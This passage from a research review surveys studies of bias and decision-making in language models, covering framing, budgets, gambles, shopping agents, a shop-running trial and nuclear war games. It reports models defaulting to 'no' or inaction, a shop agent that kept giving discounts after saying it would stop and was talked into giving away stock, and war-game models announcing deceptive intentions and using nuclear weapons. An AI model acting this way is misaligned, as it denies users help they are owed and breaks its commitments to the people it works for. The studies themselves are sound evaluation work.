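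Anchors can also arise in ordinary work. Valencia-Clavijo cites Stureborg and colleagues, who found that when a model rates a text on several attributes in turn, its earlier ratings influence the later ones. A firm that has a model score applicants on five criteria in one prompt could face the same problem, and could check for it by asking about each criterion in a separate prompt.

*A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, tested ChatGPT for 18 biases relevant to operations managers. According to *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal, ChatGPT showed human-like biases in nearly half the tests. However, it did not commit the sunk-cost fallacy, in which a manager continues a failing project because of the money already spent on it. It also did not neglect base rates, which means ignoring how common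 something is in general.

ChatGPT showed overconfidence, a preference for evidence that confirms what it already assumes, and the conjunction fallacy. In the standard example of the conjunction fallacy, people read a description of a politically active woman named Linda and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

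According to INFORMS, the researchers explain their results by saying that ChatGPT does well on problems with a clear right answer and badly on those that call for judgement. The conjunction fallacy doesn't fit this explanation, because the problems that test for it have a right answer that follows from elementary probability. ChatGPT also avoided risk, but that is an error only if the firm wants the highest average profit. Experiments with gambles measure risk aversion better.

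### Inaction and the word "no"

People often judge harm caused by action more severely than equal harm caused by inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for this bias. The models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good.

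*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models recommended inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no", a bias the human participants did not show. On the other nine problems, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did, such as donating money or helping a competitor.

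If a model answers "no" when an employee asks whether to report a fraud, the cause could be omission bias or a bias towards "no". Reversing the question, as in the hospital bed example, separates the two. Asked whether the employee should stay silent, a model with omission bias would answer "yes", while a model biased towards "no" would answer "no" again. Suppose a model says "yes" to reporting in 20% of runs and "no" to staying silent in 60%. Its underlying support for reporting is the average, 40%, and the bias towards "no" lowers the first figure and raises the second by 20 points each.

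In a second study, the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways for 474 new participants. Both biases persisted in the models, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases, and the human participants showed neither.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers, and they therefore reject earlier conclusions about models' moral views. This criticism applies less to Cheung and colleagues, because they claim that answers depend on the wording and they tested several wordings. It applies more to their finding about inaction than to their finding about "no", because the inaction finding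 requires an underlying preference that stays the same when the question is reworded.

### Where the biases come from

The obvious source of framing effects in models is human text. If people write more warmly about a 90% survival rate than about a 10% death rate, a model that learns to predict the next word will pick up the difference. Song and colleagues cite Itzhak and colleagues (2025) for the view that models inherit biases from pre-training in this way. They also attribute framing effects, like order effects, partly to the biases of the people who rate models' answers.

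The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues most directly tests when the moral biases arise. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pre-trained model, the version its developer tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers tuned on data from psychology experiments. As Dolan reports, only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

The comparison with Centaur is more informative than the one with the pre-trained model, which would also show no bias if it answered almost at random. Centaur was also trained further, on records of human choices, but did not acquire the biases. This suggests that something specific to chatbot training causes them. One plausible cause is the effort to make models avoid harm, since "no" and "do nothing" usually look like the safer answers. The evidence comes from one family of models, and the comparison does not identify which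 part of the training was responsible.

Maier, a co-author of the study, concludes that collecting people's ratings of a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases. A rater who reads a single cautious answer finds nothing wrong with it, because the bias can only be detected by comparing that answer with the same model's answer to the reversed question, which the rater never sees.

According to Huang and colleagues, Itzhak and colleagues had also found in 2024 that instruction tuning, a part of post-training, strengthens certain biases. This is compatible with their later finding about pre-training, because tuning can strengthen a tendency that was already there. Tuning can also weaken a tendency. Hagendorff and colleagues found that errors on trick questions fell sharply with the ChatGPT models, which had received chatbot training. The biases in this section therefore probably have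 more than one origin, and fixing one bias may not fix the others.

### Whether models have memorised the puzzles

Critics object that these experiments test memory rather than judgement, because the disease problem, the Linda problem and the wheel of fortune all appear in the training text, together with discussions of how people respond. A model will look more biased than it is if it repeats the typical human answer, and less biased if it repeats the textbook correction.

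Several studies avoided the familiar wording. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 200 new problems, because earlier researchers had copied three well-known ones word for word. Valencia-Clavijo excluded the question about African countries from his overall results and used other questions, such as one about French-speaking countries, and other pairs of numbers. He still found anchoring. Zhang and colleagues also used new scenarios, and their short requests for advice look nothing like the disease problem. Memory of particular puzzles therefore can't explain all of the bias.

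A model can learn the pattern of a puzzle without having seen the exact version, and this may explain more of the apparent improvement. Hagendorff and colleagues showed that a few examples can be enough. On problems like the one about the bats, GPT-3 went from 12% right to 92% after seven solved examples. On another type, where the answer simply repeats a number from the question, two examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92%. ChatGPT's high scores on new puzzles could therefore reflect training on many similar ones. The researchers could only speculate about this because OpenAI had published little about how it trained the models.

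### Whether stronger models show less bias

The best evidence that more capable models are less biased is the rise from 5% to 96% on trick questions. The framing benchmark also offers some support, since GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, changed its recommendation about twice as often as any other model.

The trend does not hold among the remaining models. GPT-5 changed its recommendation slightly more often than the smaller, older GPT-4.1-mini. It switched between yes and no seven times as often, though still rarely. INFORMS reports that GPT-4 was more accurate than its predecessor on analytical problems but sometimes showed stronger biases on questions of judgement. Cheung and colleagues found omission bias in models among the best available at the time.

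These results are consistent with each other if ability helps mainly on questions whose answers can be worked out. A better model is more likely to see that the cave was half full on day 59. But no calculation settles whether someone should put 40% of her savings into a start-up with a 60% chance of success, so the wording can affect the answer more. A buyer can't assume that a newer model is less biased on questions of this kind, but can check with little effort by running the same fifty cases in both wordings.

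### From a puzzle to a decision at work

A human-like answer does not prove a human-like process. Hagendorff and colleagues use words such as "intuition" for convenience and warn that models typically work in fundamentally different ways from people. A person might anchor by starting from the given number and adjusting too little, while a model might do so because texts often repeat numbers that they have already mentioned. Valencia-Clavijo tried to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer by deleting parts of the prompt in all 16 possible combinations. In some models the estimates moved towards the anchor even though its measured contribution did not rise. Advice that helps people, such as "consider the opposite", may therefore do nothing for a model that errs for another reason.

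A score on an isolated puzzle may also fail to predict what a model does in the middle of a conversation. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, took tests for nine biases from Malberg and colleagues and ran them on eight models, most of them from 2024. Each test appeared alone, after a neutral message from a user, or after a message in which the user showed one of the nine biases. The score compares the control answer *a₁* and the treatment answer *a₂* with reference values *y₁* and *y₂*:

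score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

where *k* is 1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as biased. If both reference values are 0 and the answers are 40 and 60, the score is 0.33 in size. If the answers are 0 and 20, it is 1, although the gap is the same 20 points.

A biased message raised the average score in six of the eight models, by 0.02 to 0.05 from starting points between 0.34 and 0.44. Most of this increase was not due to the user's bias, since a neutral message also raised the score in seven models, and in five of those it raised it more than a biased message did. Users also did not pass on their particular bias. For example, a user who showed loss aversion did not make the model especially loss-averse. The messages barely changed anchoring, but they increased the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) in every model.

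Weerasekara and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the scores, so a shift away from the usual human bias counts as much as a shift towards it. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that conversation makes models more sensitive to the biasing detail than that it makes them more human-like. Either way, a bank that tests a model with single prompts and then deploys it in a chat window is testing it under slightly different conditions from those its customers will encounter.

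In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether developers should remove these biases at all. They argue that mental shortcuts often serve people well and that wording can carry information. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because the alternatives are worse, so it is reasonable for a patient to respond to that wording. They add that removing a bias means choosing what replaces it. Making a self-driving car swerve to hit one pedestrian instead of three would remove the omission bias of a car that never swerves, but it would not be neutral either.

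The argument is more convincing for a model that talks to patients than for one that approves loans, where two applicants with the same finances deserve the same answer however their files are worded. But even for loans, consistency doesn't settle the harder question of whether the answers are good. Restating the probabilities made the advice in the framing benchmark consistent, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their scenarios include too little information about what the user wants for anyone to judge whether the advice was good.

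## Economic and strategic experiments: budgets, gambles, purchases and war games

Economists can check a person's choices for mistakes without knowing what the person wants. They collect many choices from the same person and ask whether any fixed set of preferences could explain all of them. If none could, some of the choices were mistakes.

### Choices that no preference can explain

Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas cost $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two bananas for $5. She could have bought two apples and one banana for $4, so her purchase reveals that she prefers the basket she chose. The next day, apples cost $2 and bananas cost $1. She now buys two apples and one banana for $5, although one apple and two bananas would have cost $4, which reveals the opposite preference. If she always prefers more to less, no stable preference can explain both purchases.

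The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that involve a chain of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. A utility function gives every basket a score, and the chooser picks the highest-scoring basket within the budget.

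Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest fraction *e* such that multiplying every budget by *e* makes the contradictions disappear. Our shopper twice spent $5 when the other basket cost $4. Shrinking both budgets to $4 removes the contradiction, because the other basket would then use up the whole budget each time. Her score is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, meaning she may have wasted up to 20% of her money.

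### Language models with a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first test of this kind on a language model. In each of four versions, they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, 100 points to divide between two goods at 25 pairs of prices. In the risk version, the goods were two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The other versions paired money now with money in a month, money for oneself with money for a stranger, and meat with tomatoes. The researchers repeated each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

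| Average consistency score | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in all four versions, but this advantage depended on the wording. When the prompt gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of the original "1 point = X units", the model's scores fell sharply, and by more than people's did, although the budgets were identical. When dividing money with a stranger under the new wording, the model tended to give relatively more to whichever of the two was more expensive to pay.

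A chooser can also score highly without considering prices. One who always puts 50 points on each good scores a perfect 1, because maximizing a simple utility function (the product of the two quantities) would lead to the same choices. Chen and colleagues showed that random choosers almost always fail, so the test detects carelessness, but it doesn't detect a thoughtless rule applied consistently. The estimated preferences suggest that GPT-3.5 didn't just split its points evenly but shifted spending towards the cheaper good.

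The same point counts against one of their explanations for the drop. They suggest that the unfamiliar wording made the model fall back on the even splits common in text. A model that always split evenly would have scored 1, so this model must have done so only some of the time.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000, and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 0.953 and 0.994. Replacing the open question with a list of options made the small models less consistent, as did putting all 25 decisions into one prompt. Wang and colleagues found no such loss in the large models. The weakness that Chen and colleagues found with lists therefore seems to have faded as models improved.

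It is less clear whether assigned roles affect consistency. Wang and colleagues found that telling the models to act as a person of a certain age, sex or occupation had no effect. But *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Wen found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" made choices much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

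Using only two goods also makes the test easy. Any contradiction in a set of choices then shows up between some pair of purchases, whereas with three or more goods a chooser can pass every pairwise check and still prefer bundle A to B, B to C and C to A. *Revealed Rationality* points out that richer tests would be practical, because a model will answer thousands more questions than a human volunteer would.

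### Attitudes to risk

The standard theory of choice under risk is expected utility. The chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total:

expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

If a chooser's utility is the square root of the money received, a certain $100 has a utility of 10, and a 50% chance of $220 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 14.8 = 7.4. The chooser therefore takes the $100, even though the gamble pays $110 on average. This risk aversion is a matter of preference.

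Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the tastes of 12 models. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns spread around the average), and the model had to answer with one letter. The researchers then fitted this formula to the choices:

value = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures risk aversion. A chooser with β = 0 would consider only the expected return.

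All 12 models were risk averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. This difference is large enough to reverse the choice between a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. For Qwen3-8B, near the bottom of the range, the formula favours the risky portfolio, scoring it 8.8 against 4.6 for the safe one. For Ministral-3-8B, at the top, it favours the safe portfolio, by 3.6 to 0.1. Two customers who gave identical instructions would get opposite portfolios if their banks used these two models.

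The choices were orderly in some respects. No model preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk. Preferences were also mostly transitive: a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually also preferred A to C. This matters in practice because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. Eleven of the 12 models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on transitivity, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.86.

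The models did much worse with irrelevant options. Adding a third, plainly inferior portfolio changed the odds of their choosing one of the first two over the other, which it should not do. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, where 1 means no disturbance. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the 12 models nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster regard this as harmless because either choice invests the money in the same way. It matters more when two offers are nearly equal and one seller decides which comes first.

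The models had no chance to reason before choosing, so the study covers only quick answers. The researchers were also able to give one open model a particular attitude to risk, with high precision, by training it further on a chosen value of β. A bank that knew a client's attitude to risk could use this method to match a model to that client.

### Larger models and coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), whose claim about the value of lives in different countries depended on the answer scale, also tested more broadly whether models' preferences are consistent. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. The larger the model, the better a single scale of utilities explained its choices, and the fewer circular preferences it had. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the average utility of its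 prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

Buchanan and Foster's results only partly support this. They tested two sizes of Qwen 3 and two of Llama 3.1, and in both families the larger model was slightly more transitive. But the larger model was more easily disturbed by an inferior third option, as shown by its lower score (0.32 against 0.64 for the smaller Qwen, and 0.76 against 0.92 for the smaller Llama). Larger models may rank options more reliably even though the strength of their preference still depends on the other options offered.

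### Working through a decision in steps

An operator who doesn't trust a model's quick answer can make it follow decision theory explicitly. *DeLLMa*, a method presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, has the model list the uncertain facts that matter, estimate their probabilities and compare possible outcomes. The method derives utilities from those comparisons, then uses ordinary arithmetic to find the option with the highest expected utility.

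For example, a farmer might choose between maize and sorghum when the chance of a dry year is 30%. Suppose the model's comparisons give maize a utility of 20 in a dry year and 90 in a wet one, and sorghum 60 and 70. Maize wins narrowly:

maize: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 90 = 69
sorghum: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 70 = 67

If the farmer thinks the chance of a dry year is 40%, the totals become 62 and 66, and she should plant sorghum. She can see which number the decision depends on and correct it, which she could not do with a one-line recommendation.

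The developers report up to 40% higher accuracy than competing methods, though that figure is the best case. The method's calculations also can't correct a bad estimate, so if the model gives the wrong probability for a dry year, the method can recommend the wrong crop.

### Failing to explore

Many decisions repeat, and the result of each one informs the next. A firm that always orders from the supplier with the best record so far will never learn that another has improved. Researchers study such decisions with an imaginary row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. A good player tries each machine several times before settling on one.

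A player who tests the options too few times can get stuck with the worse one. Suppose one machine pays out 60% of the time and another 50%. The player tries each once and from then on uses whichever has the better average. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better machine fails on its first try while the worse one pays. The better machine's average is then zero and the other's always stays above zero, so the player never goes back to the better machine.

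In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on problems like this. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and summarized past results instead of listing them. These models are old now, but providing a summary is still useful because software can keep the tally and leave the model less to work out.

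### Computing the right order, then changing it

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, used a repeated decision that has a known best answer. A newsvendor must order stock before knowing the demand, and unsold copies are worthless. In the experiment each unit sold for 12 francs, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. An extra unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it, times the price, exceeds its cost. The best order *q* therefore satisfies:

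probability that demand is at most q = (price − cost) / price

If a unit costs 3 francs, this probability is 0.75 and the best order is about 225. If it costs 9 francs, the probability is 0.25 and the best order is about 75. The researchers ran three models through 15 rounds at a time, told them the demand and profit after each round, and compared them with people in an experiment from 2000.

| | Average order at a cost of 3 | Average order at a cost of 9 |
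|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

People order too little when the margin is high and too much when it is low, because they stay close to average demand. The models did the same, and GPT-4 hardly adjusted its orders to the cost. At the higher cost, ordering 75 units earns about 114 francs a round on average. The average human order would earn about 45, and GPT-4's average order would lose about 85.

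The models also chased demand, even though each round's demand was independent of the last. After their largest errors, people left their order unchanged in roughly six or seven cases out of ten, while GPT-4 moved its order towards the latest demand in about nine out of ten. Models were steadier than people in the simulated auction described earlier, so steadiness in one repeated task does not guarantee it in another.

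In another experiment, Liu and colleagues supplied the formula and raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that no reasonable order could lose money. GPT-4 often worked out the right quantity but still adjusted it to "manage risk". Chen, one of the researchers, said the model would "talk itself out of it", according to *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school.

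The researchers call this a "paradox of intelligence", meaning that more capable models make worse decisions, but their figures are too weak to support that claim. GPT-4's adjustments moved its average order by only about 1%, or 13 units when the best order was 1,125. The small LLaMA model missed the best order by 11% on the same task because it miscalculated. GPT-4o came within a fraction of 1%, although without the formula it had done about as badly as GPT-4.

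CUHK Business School reports that biases persist in newer models, sometimes for different reasons, but gives no figures. It recommends having people compare the model's reasoning with its final output. A simpler solution for stock orders is to use ordinary software where a formula gives the answer, and the model where there is no formula, such as for guessing how a heatwave will affect demand.

### Shopping agents and their markets

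A shopping agent has a messier choice than a newsvendor because sellers decide what it sees. In 2025 Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Agents browsed a page of products and bought one. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels, so they could attribute differences in what the agents bought to those features.

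All the models favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns. The models were less likely to buy products marked as sponsored and more likely to buy those the platform endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings made a purchase more likely, as they do with people, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. So a seller can't choose one position on the page that is best for every agent, and a buyer who switches models may receive different products for the same request.

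Some of these effects are reasonable. A high rating is evidence of quality, and a sponsored label is at least a reason for caution. A product's position is not evidence of quality when an experimenter has shuffled the page. On a real site it might be, since shops often put popular products first, so an agent that learned from real pages may have picked up a habit that is useful there. Such habits become a problem when sellers learn to exploit them. Allouah and colleagues found that small changes to a product description, written to appeal to AI buyers, could substantially increase a seller's market share.

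Cherep and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, also from 2025. When they changed prices, ratings and persuasive messages on shopping pages, the agents' choices shifted predictably and by large amounts. Such strong responses to nudges are harder to justify in agents than in human shoppers, who have limited time and attention, because an agent can read every listing in full.

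In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, another 2025 project, customer agents searched for businesses and asked for offers, and business agents replied. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool returned the right candidates, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All of them also tended to accept the first offer they received. The researchers estimated that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

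A single question about two products would not have revealed the agents' preference for first offers. In a market, this preference would lead businesses to spend on speed instead of quality, though it may look like a small flaw in one buyer. Customers would be worse off even if every agent followed its instructions.

### Project Vend

Errors also accumulate when one decision sets up the next. If an agent makes the right decision 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of making 100 decisions without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Whether this matters depends on whether the agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

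In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the safety company Andon Labs tested this in Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real self-service shop, a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers by text message. People did the physical work.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, the model only noted the request for later. It stocked metal cubes because employees jokingly asked for them, then sold them below cost. It also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

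The discounts best show how a long test can reveal a failure that a single question would have missed. Customers persuaded the model to offer discount codes, including a general discount for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model agreed and announced a plan to stop, but within days it was offering discounts again.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, including records of customers and stock. Results improved, and weeks with a negative margin became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedure, since the model now had to check prices and delivery times before it quoted a figure. Adding a second model as chief executive helped less, because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused. Both models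 were versions of Claude, so they probably shared a tendency to please people.

Even the improved shop remained easy to exploit. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away inventory.

Unlike most of these experiments, Project Vend used real money. But the sums were small, and the customers knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed testing it. An ordinary shop would have fewer customers trying to trick the AI for fun, but perhaps more determined fraudsters.

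### Simulated wars

War games combine long chains of decisions, opponents who react, and very high stakes. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran an early and influential set in which language models led eight fictional nations and chose among diplomatic and military actions over simulated days. All five models escalated in some runs, often unpredictably. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

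In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power in six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then chose an action in secret. The actions ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers.

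At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. The next table shows each model's conduct and its wins against the other two.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strike | Reached all-out war | Games won, no deadline | Games won, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
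| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

All-out war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. Under the game's rules, each nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player had chosen. At a 10% risk, a player who takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident, so a model that always stops just below all-out war is less safe than its choices suggest.

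No model in the whole tournament used any of the eight available actions that ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. In games without a deadline, it was restrained, rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as weakening resolve, then lost when GPT-5.2 escalated. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it the safest of the three models.

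Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may account for some of the change, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Under the rules, the side that escalated more on a given turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. Escalating was therefore often the way to win, so a high rate of escalation may show skill at the game more than indifference to nuclear war. People did not play the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

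### Whether the models were only playing

The models may have treated the war games as fiction. Their training text includes thrillers and Cold War strategy, and in a story about a nuclear crisis the weapons tend to get used. If the models did treat the games as fiction, their choices don't show what they would do in a real crisis, just as launching missiles in a board game doesn't show what a person would do in a real war.

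Payne answers a related charge, that his Cold War setting led the models to imitate history. He points out that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that three models given the same scenarios behaved very differently. If the setting had dictated their play, they should have behaved alike. This is good evidence that the prompt alone did not determine the result, but it doesn't rule out the influence of fiction, because models can draw on the same stories and still behave differently.

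A better reply is that a model has little means of telling a game from a real crisis. In a real crisis it would receive a written description of events, much like the one in the game, and a habit learned from fiction could carry over. The San Francisco shop gives this some support, since the model there made poor decisions with real money and customers. But if developers train models to be more cautious whenever the stakes might be real, results from an obvious game will overstate the danger.

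No simulation can settle this, since nobody will run the experiment with real weapons. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to provide advice and analysis to officials under time pressure. His games included no officials, so they can't show how often a person would have refused to follow the model in escalating.

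## Paired audits that change only the person being judged

The experiments so far mostly varied irrelevant details of wording, order or presentation. When a model judges people, the irrelevant detail can be someone's race, sex or way of speaking. A paired audit tests whether such details affect decisions by submitting the same case twice and changing only the person's name, group or manner of speech. If the decisions favour one version much more often than the other, that change is the likely cause.

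### From posted résumés to prompts

Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known example, published in 2004, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

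Researchers compare the two acceptance rates by subtracting one from the other or dividing the lower by the higher. The second row of this table shows an invented screener that accepts most applicants.

| | White names accepted | Black names accepted | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in the 2004 study | 9.7% | 6.5% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Lenient screener | 60.0% | 56.8% | 3.2 points | 0.95 |

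The differences are equal, but only the first row would fail the "four-fifths" rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The rule treats a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024).

Auditors can also count the matched pairs in which the two decisions differ. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo reached different decisions in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favored the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points. If race had made no difference, it would have favored each name in about 698 pairs, give or take about 19.

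A small gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B decided differently in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names. The changes that cancelled look more like noise than social bias, since almost any change to the prompt can alter the decision in a borderline case.

### Seventy kinds of decision

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method well beyond hiring in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They had a language model write decision scenarios and kept 70 after checking them by hand. The scenarios ranged from mortgages, parole and organ transplants to refunds and going on a date, and "yes" was always the better answer for the person being judged. The researchers varied that person's age, race and gender, either stating race and gender outright or implying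 them through a name.

They recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 gave to "yes" and converted it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The discrimination score is a group's log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. Log odds suit this purpose because a probability already near 100% has little room to rise.

Claude 2.0's decisions favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and worked against people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when only a name signalled race, and for Black names the effect was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the scenarios in other styles did not change the general direction of the effects, but emotional wording enlarged them and a formal list of facts reduced them.

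A model wrote these paragraph-long descriptions, and Claude 2.0 is now several generations old. The study's lasting contribution is its method, which lets a developer test many uses of a model before anyone adopts them.

### Hiring audits

Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and asked eight models to rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

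Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that pass a simple bias test also pass a realistic one. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

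The mention of diversity in Meta's description was an obvious possible cause, but the gaps persisted after the researchers deleted it. Asking the model to give its reasoning before its answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could change either setting without thinking of it as a decision about fairness.

Gao and colleagues compared 14 models released between 2023 and April 2026 on fictitious applicants for 6,006 real job advertisements. The table shows five of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names.

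| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 in the audit, was also the only one with a significant gap in favour of White or male names. The later models favoured Black and female names or showed no clear gap. Because it tested only one model from 2023, the audit is better evidence about recent models than about how the field has changed.

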